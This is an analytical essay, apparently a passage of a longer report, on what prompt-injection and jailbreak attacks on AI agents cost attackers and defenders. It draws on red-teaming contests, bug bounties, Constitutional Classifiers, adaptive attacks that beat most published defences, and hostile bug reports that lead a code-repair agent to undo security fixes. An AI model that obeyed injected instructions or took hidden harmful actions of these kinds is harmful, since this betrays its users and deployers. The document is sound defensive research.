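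Reusing an attack takes much less effort than inventing one. After the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Depending on the model, one try per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten tries succeeded in nearly all of them for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. A beginner who gets hold of the finished text therefore avoids almost all of F, the development cost.

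Reusing a published attack takes little skill, whether it is a prompt or a software exploit. Inventing a prose attack seems to take a feel for how models respond and a willingness to try hundreds of variations, but not the years of programming that go into a browser exploit. Most entrants in the HackAPrompt competition wrote their prompts by hand, though some of the best teams built tools to share and test them.

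### Why attacks on the strongest model work on the others

To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena and ran them against all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of trials, depending on the model.

Attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Of the attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped analyse the data, stresses the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The pattern had also appeared in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, where models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Gray Swan's Andy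 Zou put the transfer rate in that contest at 15% to 50%, depending on the model (Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*).

Much of this follows from selection. Suppose an attack works whenever its strength is greater than the model's resistance. Then an attack that breaks the most resistant model will break all the others. Most attacks that break a model with little resistance will be weak, though some will be strong.

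But this works only if the models share a weakness. If their flaws were unrelated, an attack that broke Opus 4.5 would be no more likely than any other to break Gemini or Qwen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit something basic in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak ones rely on simpler tricks. The transfer rates fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 were stronger versions of the ordinary ones.

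The attacks on Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% of the time, about as reliably as many attacks work when repeated on their own target. Attacks rerun on the model they had originally broken succeeded at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models. However, there were only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, from at most 13 scenarios, and entrants could refine a text on one model before trying it on the next, which would inflate the transfer rates.

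Breaking the hardest target can be worth the effort for an attacker who wants to reach many agents, because the same text often works on other models. If an attacker needs 200 attempts to break Opus 4.5 and then tries the successful text once on each of the Arena's 12 other models, the published rates imply between 6 and 11 successes in 212 attempts, or one for every 20 to 34. That is about the average for the whole contest, so the attacker needs no more attempts per success than by attacking the models one at a time. A company that runs a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against the strongest one, even if nobody has targeted the company's own model.

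### How far the contests are from a real attack

Entrants in the Arena knew more than a stranger who plants text on a web page would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. After a failure they could try again, with no risk that a provider would close their account or a user would report the attack. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some of them run by default. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

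The contest was harder than real life in one respect, because attackers had to hide the harmful action from the user, and many real attackers don't need to. A thief who gets an agent to send a payment may not care if the user finds out a minute later. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply hid it well enough to pass the contest's test only about 24% of the time. Without that test, about one in 50 attempts on Opus 4.5 would have worked instead of one in 200, and about one in six on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

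Free retries are also not entirely an artificial advantage of competitions. The winner of LLMail-Inject, who would have liked to see the assistant's replies, said that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". Anyone who can open an account with the product can test text there and plant only what works. Even text that fails may work later, because models do not always respond to the same input in the same way. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that organisers of the secret-phrase contest saw failed attempts succeed with identical wording. However, attackers cannot rehearse with the victim's own conversation, files and tools.

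LLMail-Inject gives a rough idea of how attackers fare against active defences when they can't see the model's replies. About one attempt in 124 succeeded, even though both target models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, were small for the time. Depending on the defence, teams averaged between 89 and 506 attempts before their first success. At three minutes each, that is between four and 25 hours of work, whereas the hired experts, who could see every tool call the agent made, took 22 minutes per success. Some of the gap arises because a first success takes more work than later ones, but much of it probably comes from not seeing the replies.

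A contest also measures how hard it is to attack a system whose defences mostly stay the same. Gray Swan told entrants on its *Agent Red Teaming* page that it does not train its defences on their attacks, whereas a developer who discovers a real attack will usually try to block it. Microsoft did try this between the two rounds of its contest, with a blocklist meant to catch the first round's successful emails and paraphrases of them. Gray Swan has now moved from simulated scenarios to a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against production agents, which Reflection and other AI developers are sponsoring.

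## What do bug bounties pay for prose attacks?

Unlike a competition, a bug bounty has a price list, in which a company announces what it will pay for each kind of flaw in its products. These prices are an unreliable guide to an attack's market value because most companies refuse to pay for the most common prose attacks, and the ones they do pay for must meet conditions that a criminal can ignore.

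### Which attacks qualify

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, with payments from $200 to $20,000. The program excluded jailbreaks and other problems with model outputs. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's reason was that these are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a second public programme, for safety and abuse (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts indirect prompt injections that make an agent leak data or do something harmful at least half the time. It still excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. For a few dangerous subjects, mainly biology, OpenAI runs private campaigns and chooses who may enter.

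Google judges a report by its consequences, so showing that text can steer a model does not earn a bounty by itself. Google's (2023) rules for AI products already excluded harmful uses that other tools also make possible, along with any issue the company knew about. When Google set up a separate AI programme in October 2025, it excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks as such, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But one of Google's examples of a payable flaw, listed by Particle.news, is an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home.

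Microsoft's 2025 rules for its Copilot assistants were similar, and excluded injections that affect only the person who typed them. Mozilla's 0din, which opened in 2024, is the exception. It buys jailbreaks and injections that work on other companies' models, so it doesn't need to be able to fix the product.

OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time makes sense for engineers who must reproduce a fault, but it excludes attacks that would be useful to a criminal. OpenAI would pay nothing for an injection that works 5% of the time, yet at 10 cents per attempt, an attacker who already has it would spend an average of $2 per success. Many of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's Arena were also too unreliable to meet OpenAI's requirement.

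### About a tenth of the price of a software flaw

| Company | Top payment for an AI flaw | Top payment for a conventional flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $7,500 | $100,000 | 13 |
| Google, 2025 | $20,000 | $250,000 (Chrome) | 12.5 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | $30,000 | $250,000 (Hyper-V) | 8 |

These figures are maximums before bonuses. Google's AI bounties depend on what the attack achieves: up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take a seriously harmful action, up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for helping with phishing. Multipliers for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000. Microsoft's figure is for any kind of AI flaw in the products it covers, including some that involve no prose. 0din offered between $500 and $15,000 when it opened, with ordinary jailbreaks near the bottom and the theft of a model's weights at the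 top.

OpenAI's $7,500 figure comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A prompt injection that also exposes a conventional security flaw could earn more, because OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other. The gap between the two programmes' maximum rewards may have widened since. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it had raised its security maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The same announcement set a base maximum of $30,000 for ordinary critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT.

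Companies pay for a report based on what they can do with it, so the table doesn't show that prose attacks take a tenth of the work. A flaw in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running many customers' systems on one machine, can expose all of those customers, and a patch removes it. A prompt injection may expose one user at a time, and the report may not lead to a fix. OpenAI asks for recommended steps or mitigations before it will pay the full $7,500, so it is paying partly for help with the repair. A report of a very damaging attack could still be worth little to the company if nobody knows how to fix it, because the company would learn only that the problem exists.

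### Totals paid

Google paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products from 2023, when the scheme began, to October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it paid $17 million for flaws of every kind in 2025 alone, so two years of AI payments came to about 2.5% of one year's total. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 issues in the three years to March 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*, but the programme excluded jailbreaks, so we can learn almost nothing about prose attacks from that count.

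HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, reported in 2025 that valid reports of AI flaws had risen 210% in a year and reports of prompt injection 540%. It also said it had paid hackers $81 million in total over twelve months. HackerOne uses these figures to advertise its service. The 540% rise is hard to interpret without the starting count, and many more customers made their AI products eligible over the same period, which would increase reports even if attacks had not become easier.

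The number of reports also changes for other reasons. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Payout totals don't include the cost of reading all these reports.

### A week of paid prompt injection

Anthropic has begun hiring Gray Swan to run short live bounties on models before release, starting with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the next one, in which expert red-teamers spent a week competing for a pool of prizes. It is called a bug bounty, but the money was shared out as in a competition.

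The organisers wrote 11 new scenarios: four with ordinary tools, four in coding and three in computer use. They hid the models' names and let each red-teamer submit only one successful attack per scenario per model, which stopped people from collecting repeated prizes for the same break. Anthropic published neither the number of entrants nor the size of the prize pool, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per successful attack.

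| Model | All attempts | Ordinary tools | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.45% |

A success rate of 0.19% is about 530 attempts per success. Attacks succeeded about once in 32 attempts against GPT-5.5 (3.08%), once in 15 against Gemini 3.5 Flash (6.66%) and once in seven against the weakest model (14.29%). The type of agent made no consistent difference. Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable in coding and Sonnet 5 with ordinary tools, but at rates this low a few chance successes could reverse the order.

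Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections it builds into its products, while the other companies' models ran as their customers use them, which should have put Claude at a disadvantage. But the experts had only a week, with scenarios nobody had seen before. Someone with a month and one particular target might do much better than one in 530.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Both sides' costs are public for one jailbreak case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, mainly on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Its developers write a list of what is allowed and what is forbidden (the "constitution"). A language model turns the list into many example conversations, which the developers use to train two classifiers. One screens what the user types, and the other checks the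 answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got all ten answered. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power to be usable as a product.

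The developers then made a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 model-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. This version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. So the 3,000 hours and the 4.4% belong to different versions, and the 4.4% comes from a fixed set of prompts that could not be adapted to the defence.

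In the public trial that followed, participants could adapt their attacks. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to pass eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

That is $13,750 per winner, but only about $15 per hour worked across all participants. The experts hired to test *Render Before Reading* cost about $139 an hour. At that rate, the week's 3,700 hours of labour would have cost around $514,000 for one universal jailbreak. RAND's specialists needed about 37 working days, or some 300 hours, for a working software exploit. The comparison is unfair to the jailbreakers, since RAND left out failed searches and the 3,700 hours include everyone who failed, many of them amateurs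 repeating one another's work. Even so, a universal jailbreak against this safeguard clearly took more than an afternoon of a beginner's work. Each successful injection in the *Render Before Reading* tests, by contrast, cost $52.

We can also apply the formula for annual cost to the defender. Suppose a million conversations cost one cent each in computing, and each wrongful refusal costs $5 in customer annoyance (both prices are invented). The classifiers would add $2,370 in computing and 3,800 wrongful refusals, which would cost $19,000. At these prices, the false alarms cost about eight times as much as the added computing, so the developer would gain more from making the classifier more accurate than from making it smaller.

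*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a successor system in which a probe that needs little computing reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which looks at the question and the answer together. The system adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless traffic. At the same invented prices, the defender's bill falls by nearly 90%, from $21,370 to $2,600. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, which suggests that attackers do no better against it than against the earlier system.

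### The bounty before Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic used the same two-stage design to keep people from writing software exploits with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a bounty Gray Swan ran to test these safeguards.

Entrants in the public part attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, with the same classifier and a very similar probe protecting it. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic puts at "on the order of 1,000 hours" of effort. They found no universal jailbreak. Two attacks succeeded on single tasks, both among the simpler ones, and each had to be reworked for its particular question. In a private part, vetted entrants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded. Anthropic then switched the private part to hourly pay, partly to keep people interested. Good attackers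 stop trying when a prize is very hard to win, so an unclaimed bounty becomes weaker evidence of security the longer it runs.

At $139 an hour, 1,000 hours of labour would cost $139,000, or about $70,000 for each of the two narrow jailbreaks. That is within the $30,000 to $100,000 that an ordinary zero-day exploit cost before AI. But the crowd's average is a poor guide to what a good specialist would spend. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic brought in separately, spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, and got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. At the same hourly rate, one person working eight-hour days would have cost about $5,600, not counting the original method. The firm spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours on a ransomware task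 and failed.

The UK AI Security Institute got further against Fable's own safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warns against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

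The bounty's rules explain some of the difference. Entrants had no programmatic access to the model, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and take up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The ability to rewind was evidently not enough to break Fable 5's safeguards in general.

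Anthropic expects its defenses to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but does not claim that they are unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. In terms of cost per success, the plan is to add some thousands of dollars to F for each expert involved and then keep S small.

### What a bounty price can show

A claimed bounty shows that somebody found the work worth doing for the money, or for the money and reputation. Their costs were probably below the payout, perhaps far below it. An unclaimed bounty shows less, because the attack may cost more than the prize, or few capable people may have heard about the program, been allowed in, or trusted the company to pay. A criminal with a working universal jailbreak may also prefer to keep it.

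A change in price is more informative than the price itself, if the buyer is paying for the same result. Prices for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic's maximum rose from $15,000 for the prototype to $20,000 in the public trial, and then to $25,000 in a private bounty in May 2025. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten questions past its biology safeguards, on ChatGPT Agent and then on GPT-5. By July 2026, its private biology bounty was paying up to $50,000, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026).

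This pattern would make sense if attacks had become harder, and the hours that red-teamers logged against the classifiers support that explanation. But a jailbreak is also more dangerous when the model knows more biology, so a company should be willing to pay more to hear of it first, even if finding it takes no more work than before.

Bug bounties can rise even as flaws become cheaper to find, as OpenAI's rewards for conventional flaws show. In November 2026, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. AI had already made software flaws much cheaper to find, so the rewards should have fallen if they followed attackers' costs. OpenAI presumably raised them because it wanted more and better reports, and it now pays a bonus for quality.

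Hours of skilled work per success are a better measure of an attack's difficulty than dollars offered, and companies could publish them at little expense. Anthropic gives estimates for its classifiers, but OpenAI has announced prices for its biology bounties without saying how many hours entrants spent or how close they came to succeeding. Prices alone don't distinguish a $50,000 prize that ten people tried for over a weekend from one that two hundred people failed to win in two months.

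## Why is a prose attack harder to fix than a software bug?

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty because engineers can't fix them one at a time, as they do ordinary bugs. A fix hurts an attacker most when it forces them to pay for developing a new attack, but rewording a blocked prompt may cost very little.

### Patching a program and retraining a model

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters, then copies in whatever the user types. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may take control of the program. To fix this, an engineer finds the line that copies the name, adds a length check, and reruns the attack to confirm that it fails.

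The attacker could have used endless different names, but one line of code stops them all because each must be longer than 100 characters, and a computer can measure length exactly. The program probably has other flaws, and some patches prove incomplete, but an attacker who relied on this flaw now has to find another.

When one prompt succeeds, countless others would work too, and nobody knows of a property they all share that a program can check. The developer also can't look up the faulty line of code, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually respond by adding a filter that screens for similar text, or by retraining the model on examples of the attack paired with the right behaviour. Both make similar attacks less likely to work, but neither proves that no working prompt is left.

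Testing can't prove that a prose attack has been fixed. If a developer tries 300 random variations of the attack and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such variations work. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries.) But a 1% success rate can still be enough for an attacker who has many tries. The estimate also covers only the kind of variation the developer tested, and an attacker can try other kinds.

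Retraining can also damage the model's other abilities. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training small open models to resist prompt injection. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B went from completing 40% of ordinary tasks to 15%, perhaps because it had learned to give up whenever a document contained anything phrased as a command. A software patch can break things too, but a one-line change seldom affects everything a program does.

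| Step | Software flaw | Successful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Usually a few lines of code | No single place in the model |
| Make the change | Correct the code | Retrain the model or add a filter |
| Test the change | Rerun the attack and check the logic | Try many wordings and estimate the odds |
| Deliver the change | Each owner installs a patch | The provider updates a hosted model for everyone |
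| Attacker's next step | Find another flaw | Perhaps only reword the prompt |

### The cure for SQL injection

Software engineers have largely solved a problem that looks much like prompt injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Early sites built each command by joining their own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type in SQL and get the database to run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the site sends the command with a blank and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it never runs the visitor's text as a command.

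In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection can be. A database processes commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add the distinction between commands and data that the model lacks. A list of forbidden phrases is an especially weak defence because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

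Developers have built part of an equivalent to the parameterised query. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an input format that gives untrusted text its own labelled slot, and well-written software can stop the text from escaping it. The label is then about as reliable as the blank in a parameterised query. The overall protection is weaker because the model has only learned to ignore instructions in the slot, whereas the database's code guarantees that text in the blank stays data.

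SQL injection is a single vulnerability in Anderson's terms, because one measure stops every case. Prompt injections also seem to share a cause, but nobody has a measure that stops them all. Even a known fix can take a long time to spread. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010. Better defaults made them rare only after another decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, and recommends designs that limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds.

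Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop every attack. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can supply false information, without any instructions, that leads an agent to choose a harmful action on its own. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they stop a visitor's text from running as a command but don't check whether it is true.

### Twelve defences retested

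In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
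|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that an injection should upset | 2 | Over 80% for one, 95% for the other |

In the tests on agents, the attacker was a program that kept revising its text, and a task counted as broken if any version succeeded. These rates therefore don't mean that nine in ten prompts worked. When Chen and colleagues reproduced that attack, they allowed the program up to 800 tries per task.

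The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, 2% of the attacks on a fixed list succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones.

Much of the difference arises because a real attacker moves after the defender. A fixed test measures how often a defence fails against attacks that people wrote before it existed, and its designers may even have trained on similar ones. A real attacker can study the defence first and then look for the attack most likely to beat it. The best possible attack can't do worse than any on the fixed list, and it may do far better. The adaptive attack beat MELON, a defence that uses a hidden check, 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

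Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the attack program tried, the program broke 69% and the people broke all of them. The scoring favored the people, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

### What an unlimited budget leaves out

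Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. This assumption is standard in security research and is the right one for testing a claim that a defence is robust. But we can learn little from their results about the cost of each successful attack, because attacks could succeed 95% of the time both against a defence that does nothing and against one that raises the attacker's cost from $1 to $1,000.

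For one task in the contest, participants attacked six models with and without MELON. The share of submissions that worked was lower with MELON on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. So a defence may still multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs, even if adaptive attacks beat it 95% of the time.

That comparison may be misleading. On a different task in the same contest, attacks succeeded more often with the filter PromptGuard than without it, again on five of six models. Probably either different people attacked the two versions or the same people had improved by the time they reached the second, since the filter is unlikely to have helped them. Either could have distorted the MELON figures too.

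Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to resist injections and ran the adaptive attack on 80 tasks. The attack succeeded on seven (8.8%), compared with 81.3% for the model without this training and 78.8% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign's training. The roughly estimated average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 on a less robust version to $34.90.

Those averages leave out the failures, which an attacker also pays for. The successful attacks on the trained model took 227 tries on average, so each try cost about 15 cents. At that price, 73 failures of 800 tries each would cost roughly $9,000, bringing the full cost per success to about $1,300. The same calculation gives less than $20 for the less robust version. With failures included, training therefore made each success more than 70 times as expensive, rather than about six times.

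An attacker could reduce the $1,300 by giving up sooner on difficult tasks or by using a cheaper attack program. Chen and colleagues have since released one that can make all 64,000 tries for less than $200. If it found the same seven successes, each would cost less than $29. Because the price can fall without any change to the defence, the study that assumed a large budget was right to leave price out of its test of robustness.

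### When a larger set of attacks gives a weaker defence

To retrain a model against attacks, developers first need examples of them. They often collect these by running an automated attacker and keeping every text that works. He et al. tested whether collecting more successful attacks produces a better defence.

Researchers ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of injections and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attacks absent from both training sets. The copy trained on PISmith's larger set was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%) under whichever attack worked best, compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy.

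The study tested two models with two training methods, and the larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The gap was eight tasks in one of those three but only one or two in the others, and in the fourth setup the larger set did better by one task. The case against the larger set therefore rests mostly on one setup. The study also does not show that training made the models worse than no training would have. He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the tasks were known weak spots.

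Repetition probably explains at least part of the gap. An attack program that earns a reward for each success can keep using one trick in new words. Researchers used language models to sort two such programs' injections by strategy, and found that both programs produced few new strategies after an early point. They had not checked the models' judgements against human ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, points out that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, many of them may have been the same attack.

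He and colleagues then built their own attack program, which earns an extra reward for using a new strategy. It collected the largest set, 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, and training on its sets gave the strongest defence in all four setups, with worst-case rates of 2.5% to 20%. A large set is evidently not a problem if its attacks are varied enough. When they also used an improved training method, attackers with about 250 tries per task broke at most 10% of the 40 tasks on any of three models. But a small model wrote those attacks, so a stronger attacker might do better.

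These results suggest counting attack strategies instead of wordings. Developers can't train a model on every possible wording, but there may be few enough strategies for them to make real progress, though nobody has a complete list.

### Where the defender has the advantage

One round of training can weaken a whole family of attacks, which a patch for a single software flaw rarely does. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on injections from one automated method, which made up to 240 tries at each of about 19,000 examples. When they attacked the model with three other methods, the average success rate was 10.5%, compared with 89.6% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign's training. They also trained a Qwen model using only written injections, and it resisted instructions hidden in images through 1,600 tries per case.

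Defenders can also reuse the attacks they generate for training. Training the Llama model took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips, or 288 chip-hours, because the method had to generate new attacks throughout. Chen and colleagues saved those attacks and used them to train the much larger Qwen model in 56 chip-hours. Attackers save effort in a similar way when a prompt that works on one model also works on another. But Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved, and many of the attacks that still work on their model resemble ordinary social engineering.

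A fix for a model is often easier to deliver as well. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for all its users at once, while a software maker has to wait for customers to install a patch. Attackers exploit publicly known flaws during that delay. Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 relies on these fast updates. Open models don't have this advantage, because people who have downloaded one keep the old version until they replace it.

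Attackers also have less privacy when they practise on a hosted model. Someone writing a software exploit can usually test it on their own copy of the program, where its maker can't see the attempts. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send each attempt to the provider's servers, and hundreds may fail before one works. David C therefore advises organisations to log what their systems do and investigate failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker still refining an attack. Attackers can practise privately on an open model, but attacks that break a weak model rarely work on a stronger one.

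## What does it cost to defend an agent?

Defending an agent takes computing and staff time, and it slows the agent down. The defence also stops the agent from finishing some tasks it would otherwise complete. This is often the largest loss, though it doesn't appear on any invoice.

Many of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. Researchers run the tasks with and without planted injections to measure how many attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still does.

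### Training the model to resist

Robustness training can use little computing. The two training runs by Chen and colleagues took 288 and 56 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, they would cost $864 and $168, not counting salaries or failed experiments. Frontier models are much larger, and comparable figures for them are hard to find.

A model trained to resist attacks runs no slower than before, but it becomes less useful. *ToolFence* (2026) reports AgentDojo results for Llama 3.3 70B with two older training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. With StruQ, attack success fell from 15.5% to 3.4%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 50.2%. With SecAlign, attack success fell to 1.5% and harmless tasks completed to 48.1%.

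Training a model to resist attacks doesn't always make it less useful. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B cut the attack success rate on the easiest AgentDojo tasks from 4.2% to 0.9%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 25% to 32%. More training cut attack success to zero but lowered completion to 28%. Both sets of results come from standard attacks, so they are better evidence of how training affects usefulness than of how well it would hold up against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

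### Red-teaming again and again

Developers have to repeat red-teaming as their products and the attacks change. The prizes for Gray Swan's two large red-teaming contests totaled about $212,000, not including the cost of running them.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a smaller arrangement for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier that checks the agent's actions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

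If the classifier starts by catching 88 attacks in 100, the improved version catches six that it used to miss, but that 2% loss means it now misses nearly two that it used to catch, which cancels more than a quarter of the gain. Developers therefore have to retest old attacks as well as look for new ones. Anthropic didn't say what the pilot cost. Two experts working full time for two weeks would cost about $22,000 at $139 an hour, the rate for the red-teamers in *Render Before Reading*.

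### Filters on what the agent reads and does

Small classifiers that read incoming text add almost no delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that agents with some of these classifiers ran as fast as an undefended agent or faster, because the classifiers remove text the agent would otherwise have to process. Using a full language model as the filter takes longer. PromptArmor, which has a model clean up what the agent reads, raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 9.5 seconds in the *ToolFence* tests. Asking a model to judge every action made the agent take 3.6 times as long.

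Token use can grow just as fast. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two guard systems roughly quadrupled the tokens an agent used over 286 coding tasks, because they called another model each time the agent used a tool. Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers use a two-stage design that keeps the added computing to about 1%.

A filter that is cheap to run can still stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on GPT-4o, which completed 83% of the harmless tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark without a defence. A small injection detector cut that to 41% and still let 8% of attacks succeed. A "sanitizer", a language model that deletes suspicious instructions from everything the tools return, kept completion at 74% and stopped every attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks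 are weak, so the 74% completion rate is more informative than the perfect security score.

### A bug report that costs $0.0003 to write

Researchers rarely work out the cost of both an attack and the defense against it. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) does so for automated repair systems, which read a bug report, change the program's code and propose the change to the project. Anyone can file a report on an open-source project, so an attacker can request a harmful change, such as undoing an earlier security fix.

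Przymus and colleagues used a small open model to write 51 hostile bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, a code repair system. It proposed a code change for every report, and 46 of the changes (90%) did what the attacker wanted. The best screening tool they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini with a custom prompt, caught 24 of the 51 reports (47%).

| Step | Cost per report | Multiple of the attacker's cost |
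|---|---|---|
| Writing a hostile report | $0.0003 | 1 |
| Screening a report | $0.0027 | 9 |
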